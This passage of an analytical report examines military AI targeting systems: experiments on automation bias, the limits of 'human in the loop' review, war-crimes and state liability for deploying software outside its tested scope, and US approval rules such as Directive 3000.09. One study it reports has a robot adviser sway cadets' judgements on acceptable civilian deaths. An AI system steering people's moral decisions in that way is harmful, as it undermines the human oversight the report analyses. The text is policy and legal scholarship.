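This was not simple obedience. People who reversed had been only about 50 per cent confident to begin with, against 66 per cent for those who held firm, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, giving way was reasonable. Suppose an approver is right 70 per cent of the time, believes the software is right 90 per cent of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the chance that the approver is the one who is right is:

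(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 21 per cent

If the software is only guessing, the figure is 70 per cent, and the approver should not change their decision. So the participants' main mistake was their belief about the robot. In an army, approvers get their beliefs about a system largely from the people who deploy it. In the river town, for example, the reassuring figure of nine launchers in ten came from a desert.

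### Friendly or hostile aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time after advice from the AI. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Some of these switches were to the right answer, so the figures measure the AI's influence, not how often it misled people.

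The researchers also varied how they described the adviser. Some participants read that it had undergone extensive testing "under these conditions", and others that it was still being tested. This is similar to the difference between using a system inside and outside its scope, but it changed how often people switched after AI advice by less than two percentage points.

Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow an AI's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those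 in which the AI was right, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the matched public switched at almost the same rate either way. The cadets' response is encouraging, but approvers can use information about testing only if someone gives it to them.

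Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that undue distrust is more common than undue trust. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful because the comparison probably includes many trials in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, so the cadet had nothing to change. The comparison uses 516 trials, which is nearly all of the easier trials with AI advice. There were about 519 of these, since 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them.

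A smaller study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), looked at moral judgement instead of identification. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, even though more civilians would die, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human were equally persuasive, although several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. When the adviser then argued the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no correct answer and every cadet received advice, so the study can't separate automation bias from ordinary reconsideration. It does suggest that an approver's view of acceptable civilian harm can change as easily as their view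 of what is in a picture.

### How a targeting room differs

None of these participants was approving a real strike. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military procedures for detecting threats, and they want studies of people with relevant expertise. Trained staff may know the area, have a second source of intelligence or be able to ask a legal adviser. They also know that a mistake will kill someone. These differences could make them better at catching errors than the students in these experiments.

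Other differences could make them worse. Participants in all four studies gave their own answer before receiving advice, whereas the approver in the river town saw the software's mark first. No superior was pressing the participants for more targets, and the West Point survey took about 12 minutes, much less than a shift of dozens of approvals. People may also check a system less well when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

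The aircraft experiments also could not measure what happens when a system gives no warning and people therefore assume that nothing is wrong. An approver whose screen shows no civilians may conclude that there are none, even if the software never checked for them.

The percentages therefore can't be applied to a real headquarters. Accounts of real headquarters also conflict. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Lavender checks lasted seconds were probably incorrect, and that its use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. The experiments do support the claim that people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation when they have little to check it against and believe the machine is better than they are.

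### The approval button and the moral crumple zone

In September 2026, witnesses at a US congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, raised the same doubt about real operations. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. Mysyshyn said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system. Participants in the experiments deferred to the AI under these same conditions, though Mysyshyn was giving testimony rather than reporting measurements.

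The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told the soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Soldiers can misread faces too, but Ellison had a source of information that did not depend on software, which an approver with a score and a blurred picture lacks.

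Official language hides this difference. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for how well the human does their part. DiNapoli adds that the phrase draws attention away from people's earlier decisions and encourages policymakers simply to put a person somewhere in the process.

That person may then end up in a moral crumple zone, where the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) expects this wherever an organisation has not set out in advance who is responsible for what. Longo writes that operators may keep the formal responsibility after losing any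 practical means to interrupt or object.

Experiments on blame give this idea some indirect support. Tossell and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction, though the difference was smaller when the robot seemed more human. Kahn and colleagues cite other studies which found that people judge harmful inaction more leniently than harmful action, even when the result is the same. These findings do not establish how people would divide the blame for one strike among the approver, the commander, the manufacturer and the machine.

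These experiments give a reason to expect that people will judge the deployer too leniently. The approver acts by pressing the button, while the deployer's faults are often omissions, such as not asking for a test in a town or not assigning enough reviewers. If people blame acts more than omissions in targeting errors, as they do with other harms, they may blame the approver more even where the deployer did more to raise the risk.

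### Counting on a weak check

Commanders may defend their use of an imperfect system by saying that a person would review its output. The strength of that defense depends on how many errors the review catches. Suppose a hypothetical system recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Five wrong recommendations get through if the approvers catch 45, but 40 get through if they catch only ten. A commander who assumes the higher catch rate without checking is guessing about something that matters as much as the software's own error rate. Relying on the review is part of the decision to deploy the system, so the deployer is responsible for it.

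An army can hardly claim not to know about automation bias. Psychologists were writing about it in the 1990s, and by October 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce it. A general may never have heard the term, but if the government endorsed the declaration, its defence ministry should have told the general about it. Kahn and colleagues argue that if staff are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error is caused by a decision high in the organisation rather than by the operator's bias.

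An army can test its review by putting known false targets into exercises and counting how many the approvers reject. Mysyshyn told the commission that tests should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. But according to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended.

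Deployment can be justified despite weak review if the system is accurate enough that its errors would be tolerable with no review at all. A commander who does not know which errors the approvers catch should judge the system as if there were no review. An approver who can see market stalls in the picture and approves anyway still deserves blame, however badly the commander planned.

### Training, time and better screens

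The West Point results are the main evidence that armies can improve human review of AI recommendations through training, though Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged the commission to support special instruction for targeting and intelligence staff. In the practice rounds, the cadets scored 77 per cent and the public 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, and none of these predicted who would follow it. So the cadets' advantage probably did not come simply from knowing more about AI. It may have come from military training, from the kind of person West Point admits, or from the three years between the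 two surveys, when chatbots became common.

A short course in AI could do harm. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice most, and Horowitz and Kahn compare them to beginners who overestimate what they know. But the survey did not track anyone through a course, so it can't show that a course would have this effect.

More time should help if the approver has something to examine. In the same survey, people switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Longer checks of a full target list also require more officers. One officer spending 20 seconds on each target can check 1,000 in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the same list takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 officers.

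Holbrook and colleagues suggest designing the screen so that people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or see it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Their own participants had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Explaining the AI's reasoning instead is risky, because detailed explanations can overload users and make them more likely to accept the output, according to evidence reviewed in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026).

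Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs get users to check the output independently. For the yard in the river town, such a design would show the approver the date of the depot entry and a recent picture taken on a market day. Somebody would have to collect that picture, and the approver would need the authority to delay the strike until it arrived.

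## War crimes law and the reckless decision to deploy

Many of the lawyers who analysed the US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 concluded that it broke the law of war, but they disagreed about whether anyone had committed a crime. The state is responsible for a breach of that law. A court can also imprison an individual for a war crime, which is a serious breach committed with a guilty state of mind. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats deliberate or reckless conduct as enough, while other lawyers set a higher standard. Using a system outside its scope can easily lead to a breach, but convicting the deployer is much harder because it depends on what the deployer knew and which court hears the case.

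### The duties of a deployer

*Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, contains the main duties. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify targets. They must also choose means and methods of attack that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. They must not launch an attack if they can expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

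The general who ordered the launcher software to be used in the river town was planning attacks, so these duties applied to that order as well as to each later approval. The staff used the software to find targets, so verifying a target properly meant finding out whether the software worked in towns. The ministry's official, by contrast, approved the software a year earlier and was not planning any attack. States must review new weapons, and the Protocol's general duty of constant care to spare civilians covers all military operations, but neither rule makes the official a planner of the strike.

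What is feasible depends partly on rank. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, quotes commentators who point out that a senior commander has the authority to take measures that a junior one cannot, so the duty to obtain information may extend to the top of the chain of command. The approver in the river town had four minutes, too little time to order a trial of the software on local recordings, but the general could have ordered one in the weeks before.

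Lawyers have applied the same reasoning to data. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that the duty to do everything feasible requires at least reasonably current information about a fixed target. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the lawyer Marta Bo says that planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and have it flag old entries. She considers failing to do this a breach of the duty to take precautions, so on her view a deployer can break the law by configuring the software badly, before anyone has picked a target.

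Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one. An autonomous weapon that hit vehicles in a town almost at random would clearly fall into the second category. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify, because the missile lands where the approver intended. There is also no agreed error rate at which a system becomes indiscriminate. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether 50 or 70 per cent would be enough and calls the question complex. It will usually be easier to show that the deployer failed to verify targets than that the attack was indiscriminate.

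In case of doubt, the Protocol requires that houses and schools, as well as people, be presumed civilian. A deployer who knows that a system's scores are unreliable in a particular area has reason to doubt every target it recommends there. The people who approve the targets may not have that doubt, because nobody has told them the scores are unreliable.

### Why a breach is not automatically a crime

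An army can break some laws of war without anyone committing a war crime. Rona, in *The Iranian School Strike*, gives the example of the Geneva Conventions' requirement to let prisoners of war have musical instruments. Failing to take precautions is a far graver breach, but it is also missing from the war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Rona, who worked on the document that defines the elements of these crimes, says the drafters deliberately left it out because they thought the standards too vague for criminal punishment.

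The two treaties also set different standards for excessive civilian harm. The Protocol prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause it. Article 8 punishes only a person who launches an attack knowing that it "will" cause harm, and the harm must be "clearly excessive". A commander who expected no deaths but should have expected forty has violated the Protocol but has not committed the crime in Article 8.

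Bo told the Asser Institute that a gross failure to verify a target may still help to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. If an officer refuses to look at a picture that would take a minute to open, a judge may infer that the officer did not care what was in it. In the case of Minab, Bo thinks it would be difficult to deny that the planners either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Conscious acceptance is more plausible than intent, but proving it requires evidence that somebody thought about the risk, and planners who were merely careless may never have done so.

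### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the mental standard for the ICC's crimes. "Unless otherwise provided", a person must act with intent and knowledge, and the article defines these separately for three things:

1. **Conduct.** The person means to do the act. A commander who orders a strike meets this condition.
2. **Consequences.** The person means to cause them, or is aware that they "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
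3. **Circumstances.** The person is aware that they exist, for example that a building is a school.

The war crime closest to a mistaken strike is intentionally directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Someone who attacks a pipe truck in the sincere belief that it is a rocket launcher lacks that intent. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element of the crime. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, so an honest but careless belief can defeat the charge.

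Recklessness does not fit this wording well, because a reckless person is aware that a consequence may occur, not that it will. The court's judges have disagreed about this. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that intent could include knowingly taking a risk and accepting the result. Two years later another chamber, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, rejected this reading, and the court's later decisions have generally been closer to the second view. Lawyers who want to include recklessness can point to the words "unless otherwise provided" and argue that other parts of the law set a lower standard for particular war crimes. Article 22 makes this argument harder, because it requires judges to define crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

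Other courts have gone further. Kumar recounts two rulings by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s. It held in the Delalić case (1998) that judges may infer intention from excessive risk-taking, and in the Galić case (2003) that a person who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians, without wanting to kill them. William Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the tribunal, spoke of "a high degree of recklessness", so even this broader standard does not cover every risk. The ICC can consider such rulings but does not have to follow them. National law can also be broader than the Rome Statute, as in the Dutch test for using a weapon in an unsuitable setting.

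The choice of legal standard can decide a case. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, UN investigators judged the Minab strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime because US forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Just Security applied Article 30 in March to what was then known, and thought the same strike fell well short of an intentional attack on civilians.

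### A machine is not a subordinate

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is also criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command if the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them and failed to take reasonable measures. A general who never asked where the software had been tested seems to fit the "should have known" standard. Just Security gives the test as knowing or consciously disregarding clear information, but Article 28 applies that higher standard only to superiors who are not military commanders.

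Article 28 makes a commander responsible for other people's crimes, so an autonomous weapon does not count as one of the commander's forces. The ICC tries only human beings, and a weapon has neither intent nor knowledge, so it cannot commit the crime that the commander was supposed to prevent. Alessandra Spadaro, whom Bo cites, makes this point in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

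Decision support systems place human subordinates between the commander and the strike, but Article 28 often still does not apply. If the approver honestly took the truck for a launcher, the approver committed no crime either. The general should have known that the software made mistakes in towns, which is not the same as knowing that staff were committing crimes. Article 28 becomes relevant if, say, an analyst knowingly lists civilians to fill a quota and the commander ignores the signs, or learns of it later and does not report it.

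*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which deals with cyber weapons, adds a problem of timing. In the Blaškić case, the ICTY's appeals judges refused to convict a superior for mere negligence and required information that had actually put the superior on notice of offences. The ICC's standard is broader, but a system that acts at machine speed may give the commander no warning before the harm is done. Any warning would then have to come from tests and earlier incidents.

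### What binds the United States

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but it accepts the basic rules on precautions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual interprets these rules fairly leniently. As Kumar describes it, soldiers must distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets in good faith, based on the information they have, and poor military judgement is not by itself a breach. Just Security interprets the good-faith standard as requiring a reasonable belief, which leaves room to ask why the information was poor.

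The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute either. The ICC can still prosecute American officers for crimes on the territory of a member state, because Article 12 gives it jurisdiction there whatever the nationality of the accused. Iran is not a member, so the ICC has no jurisdiction over an American strike there unless Iran accepts it by a special declaration or the UN Security Council refers the case. The United States could veto a referral.

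Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act already makes some failures of precaution a crime, because it incorporates a rule from the Hague Convention of 1907. Under that rule, an army bombarding a place must take all necessary steps to spare, as far as possible, hospitals, historic monuments and buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The rule does not list schools, though Rona thinks they can reasonably be included. Even if a court agreed, the rule would not protect a vegetable market. Just Security emphasises other parts of the Act, which punish murder and intentional injury but exclude collateral damage and lawful attacks. It is therefore uncertain whether a prosecution based on Rona's argument would succeed, but one over deaths could be brought many years later, because the Act allows the death penalty for war crimes that result in death and such cases have no time limit.

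US forces usually handle these cases through the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), which has no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder. Where an offence requires acting "willfully", that generally means on purpose, and recklessness is not enough. After US aircraft repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found breaches of the law of armed conflict but no war crimes, reasoning that the term is typically reserved for intentional acts.

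Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the UCMJ, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but does not have to prove that the accused meant to hit civilians. The offence suits a careless deployer well, provided someone had clearly assigned the duty to check. But it covers only people in uniform, so it leaves out company engineers and civilian officials, including the Secretary of Defense. It also punishes the neglect rather than the killing, which the victims' families may find inadequate.

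### Three colonels and the launcher software

Suppose three colonels, each in a different town, order their staff to find targets with the launcher software, which has been tested only in open desert. In each town, an approver accepts a pipe truck as a launcher, and the strike kills civilians.

The testers sent Colonel Adams a memo estimating that one strike in ten would hit a civilian vehicle, even after the approvers' checks. Adams read it and ordered 30 strikes anyway. Colonel Baker received a test report that mentioned the desert on its second page, but did not open it or ask anyone about it. Colonel Clark did ask, and the defence ministry replied in writing that the software had passed its tests in towns. The reply was false, but nothing in it looked suspicious.

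| Standard | Adams, who was told | Baker, who did not ask | Clark, who was misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions in attack | Breached, unless extra checks dealt with the risk | Breached | Probably not breached by Clark |
| Intent and knowledge (Article 30) | Doubtful | Not met if the belief was honest | Not met |
| Recklessness (ICTY) | Probably met, unless the risk was justified | Not met, unless Baker avoided the report on purpose | Not met |
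| Dereliction of duty (if American) | Possibly wilful | Probably negligent | Unlikely |

Adams is the hardest case for the ICC. Adams thinks each target is 90 per cent likely to be a launcher, which is hardly knowledge that it is civilian. But over 30 strikes, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, so a prosecutor could argue that Adams knew civilian deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events.

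This argument is too broad, because it would also make criminals of careful commanders if their war lasted long enough. A system that makes one wrongful attack in every 1,000 strikes has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one over 3,000 strikes. Something else must distinguish Adams from these commanders, such as the much higher error rate or a safer method that Adams could have used. A court applying a recklessness standard would consider such factors directly, because it would have to decide whether the risk was justified, whereas under Article 30 it would consider only what Adams intended and knew.

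Ignorance can be a legal advantage. Adams, who read the memo, is in more legal danger than Baker, who read nothing, although Baker's troops may kill just as many people. Many national courts limit this advantage by treating people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it. If Baker left the report closed because a colleague had hinted at bad results, a court might treat Baker this way. If Baker was merely busy, negligent dereliction is probably the most serious charge that would succeed.

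Clark did what a reasonable commander should, so the next question is whether the official who wrote the ministry's reply is criminally liable. Article 25 of the Rome Statute lets the court convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. But the official would still need to have had the required intent, and an official who lied to protect the project's budget probably did not want anyone to bomb a pipe truck. If the official is an American civilian, dereliction under the UCMJ does not apply either. The person most to blame for the deaths might then face only a charge of making a false statement, or no charge at all.

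### Heller and Bo on the gap

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, would not regard Clark's case as a special problem of AI. In a 2023 article that Bo summarises, he argues that wars already include many deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. A soldier commits no crime by shooting at a vehicle sincerely believed to be an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller thinks a gap in criminal responsibility created by autonomous weapons would matter only if it were larger than the one that exists when states use only human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because machines lack the fear, anger and mental biases that lead soldiers to misidentify targets.

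Bo agrees that the gap exists but does not accept that it is inevitable, and rejects the comparison behind Heller's argument. Armies mostly combine people with machines, so there are few purely human or purely machine errors to count. Engineers' assumptions affect what the software recommends, which in turn affects what the approver does. Armies also publish no reliable statistics on human targeting errors, so there is nothing to compare a machine's error rate with. The machine's error rate is itself measured on a sample and may not hold in new circumstances. This last objection is decisive for a system used outside its scope, because Heller's expectation of greater accuracy depends on performance that nobody has measured under those conditions.

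Heller's test also leaves unclear whether "larger" is measured per strike or in total. As with Simpson and Müller's standard, software that makes fewer mistakes per strike can still make more in total if it allows many more strikes, and the families of the dead have reason to care about the total.

Mistakes by soldiers and by software also differ in their causes, which supports Bo's argument. A hundred soldiers who each misidentify a target may do so for a hundred separate reasons, but if software makes the same mistake a hundred times, a single decision to deploy it may be behind them all, and a test might have revealed the problem in advance. Bo draws on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone in a targeting process can blame someone else. For example, the analyst feels pushed by the commander into a low casualty estimate, and the commander trusts the estimate. Kumar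 adds that Hathaway and Khan trace many "mistakes" to predictable failures in the system. Such failures are easier to investigate than a soldier's split-second impression, if the army keeps the records.

Bo writes that the war crimes of unlawful attack currently require direct intent, but expects the law to rely more on whether people could foresee and understand a risk, and to punish failures of supervision more often. Courts may also have to decide when programmers and weapons reviewers contribute to a crime. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. Judges must define crimes strictly, so they have limited freedom to lower the intent standard themselves. States would probably have to change the law, and those with the most advanced systems have the least reason to do so.

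Bo is also wary of holding the commander responsible in every case. After accidents with highly automated aircraft, pilots often still took the blame even as control passed to the machine. Always convicting the person who deployed the system could repeat this mistake at a higher rank, and Clark would be convicted unfairly.

### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. Malik and colleagues conclude that when a military command fields an autonomous system, the final act is attributable to the state regardless of who or what carried it out. The state owes full reparation for any breach, which Human Rights Watch notes includes compensation and rehabilitation. State responsibility matters most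 in Clark's case. The ministry's false reply may excuse Clark, but the ministry is part of the same state, which can hardly use its own misinformation as a defence.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided claims from the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000, applied this kind of reasoning to the air raid on Mekele that the Dutch advisers had cited. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs on a school and the houses around it. The commission was not persuaded that Eritrea had aimed at them, since a nearby airport was a much more useful target. It recognised that the pilots and the people who programmed the aircraft's computers were inexperienced, and that somebody might have loaded inaccurate target data. In 2004 it still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

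Inexperience might have helped an individual pilot in a criminal trial, because it makes an honest mistake more believable, but it did not excuse the state that sent inexperienced pilots to bomb an airport next to a town. The same reasoning should apply to a state that deploys untested software in a town, although the ruling binds only Eritrea and Ethiopia.

The Mekele case is unusual because the two governments had agreed to let a commission decide their claims. Without such an agreement, a claim needs another body with jurisdiction, such as the International Court of Justice. Rona lists several possible bodies but thinks the United States is unlikely to have to answer for Minab. The United States usually makes *ex gratia* payments, which, according to Kumar, admit no wrongdoing and do not aim to meet international standards of compensation.

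### Crootof's proposal to compensate without a crime

Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2022) that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap" (quoted in Bo). War crimes law covers individuals who commit serious violations, and state responsibility covers breaches. If an attack was lawful but killed civilians by mistake, nobody owes their families anything. Crootof proposes that states pay for civilian harm in war even if the act that caused it was lawful. Her proposal goes further than the strict liability that the Dutch advisers suggested, which would not have covered lawful attacks on military targets.

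The model is ordinary tort law, under which a company may have to compensate someone it has injured even if nobody there committed a crime. The victims of all three colonels would have a claim. The victims' families would not need to prove what each colonel had read, which would be very hard to do from a town in a war zone.

Crootof also hopes that having to pay would make states more careful. At an invented rate of $100,000 per death, ten wrongful attacks that killed four people each would cost $4 million. Testing the software on recordings from the town would cost far less, so a ministry that expected to pay would have a reason to do it. But $4 million is a small sum for an army whose missiles can cost more than $1 million each. One of the main objections to the proposal is that a rich state might treat the payments as a fee and carry on. Prosecutions could continue alongside the payments,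 as they do in domestic law, but a government that has already paid may feel less pressure to investigate.

Another objection is that a country defending itself against an invasion would have to pay for civilians killed in its lawful attacks. The regime could make exceptions for such cases, but each exception would revive the disputes about fault that Crootof wants victims to avoid. Families would still have to prove which side's weapon killed their relatives.

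The greatest obstacle is getting states to agree to pay for conduct that is now lawful, and those that fight most often would pay most. A single state could start by passing a domestic law that gives recipients a right to the payments it now makes voluntarily, but it would then bear a cost that its rivals did not.

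## How the US military approves a system for a task

The three colonels gave the same order and differed mainly in what they knew about the launcher software's tests. Commanders get much of their knowledge of a system from the people who tested and approved it, so the approval rules help determine whether a later mistake is reckless, careless or innocent. The US has detailed rules for autonomous weapons but much less detailed ones for software that only recommends targets.

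### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The first condition is "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to a 2018 US government paper, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and those decisions can be enough without manual control.

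Testers must confirm that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its users intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. If the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning, testers must test it again.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it goes into service, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and again from the vice chairman. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and Congress now requires the Pentagon to report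 any waiver. The policy has the advantage of naming the approving offices in advance, since few of the decisions behind the Patriot shootings were attributed to a named person.

The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use them with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The military must provide training and doctrine that explain what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and a display that trained operators readily understand. If the launcher software had been an autonomous weapon, Colonel Adams, who ignored a memo about its errors, would probably have violated this policy. The violation could help a prosecutor prove the duty that a dereliction charge depends on, though it is not a crime in itself. Colonel Baker, who never opened the test report, might reply that nobody had provided the training.

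The duty to retest is easiest to apply when engineers have changed the software. When a general moves an approved system from the desert to a town, the software stays the same, and probably no tester or under secretary is involved. The main restraint on the general is then the duty of care, which is hard to fulfil without good information about the system's limits.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive to account for AI's rapid progress, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. By law, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

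The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests what the Pentagon may want. According to NDTV, it says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not provide them.

### Software that is not a weapon

Almost none of this would apply to the launcher software, because the directive covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a human operator has selected. A guided missile fired at the yard would meet that definition because the officer selected the truck. The definition does not depend on how the officer came to select it, or on whether the software that suggested it worked in towns.

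This limit is practical because officers choose targets with the help of maps, phone records and spreadsheets, and sending every such tool to three senior officials would halt the work. The directive would apply if the software passed its choices to a weapon without a human decision, because the two together would then form an autonomous weapon. But the exemption makes sense only if the person approving a target really decides, which an officer who accepts a name after 20 seconds barely does.

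Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon has had its lawyers review new weapons since the 1970s.

"Means or method" is broader than "weapon", and there is a good argument that it includes software an army relies on to choose targets. An army that starts bombing people because of a suspicion score has adopted a new method, even if the bombs are old. The counterargument is that the software injures nobody and the bombs have already passed review. The text of Article 36 does not settle the question. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can't easily find out which states examine such software.

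A review might not have saved the traders in the river town. Reviewers generally consider a weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse. If the ministry's lawyers expected the army to use the launcher software in open desert, they could have correctly found it lawful. Approving it only under written conditions, as in the Netherlands, would have given the general a clearer warning.

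### How the Pentagon buys software

The Pentagon commonly buys AI systems of this kind through its Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules meant to deliver software quickly and in small steps. In the planning phase, the office in charge of a programme writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. In the execution phase, it builds and releases the software in repeated rounds.

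In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether these rules give an office enough guidance when the software contains AI. They invented two programmes, one for an AI system and one for ordinary software, divided each into steps, and followed both through the planning phase. At each point where the office would have to write a document or make a decision, they recorded whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support on matters specific to AI.

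Support was consistent for cybersecurity and for building software in separate parts. It was weak or missing for managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it, and responding when its performance declines as conditions change. Guidance on human oversight is mainly in supplementary documents, not in the plans and reviews that every programme must complete. Lugo and Davis conclude that offices have to rely on their own, inconsistent interpretations.

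An office buying targeting software might therefore finish its planning and start development before anyone has checked whether an approver can catch the software's errors. Some offices will check anyway, but Lugo and Davis analysed documents and did not observe offices, so they could not measure how often this happens. They list twenty documents that an office may have to consult, some binding and some advisory, and Directive 3000.09 is not among them.

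They recommend a branch of the pathway for AI and changes to its standard documents, but not a wholly separate process. For targeting software, one such change could require the test strategy to include a trial with known false targets, and development to stop if approvers accept too many of them. Without a fixed step like this, a commander may reasonably assume that somebody tested whether approvers catch false targets when nobody did.

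### Project Maven in Somalia

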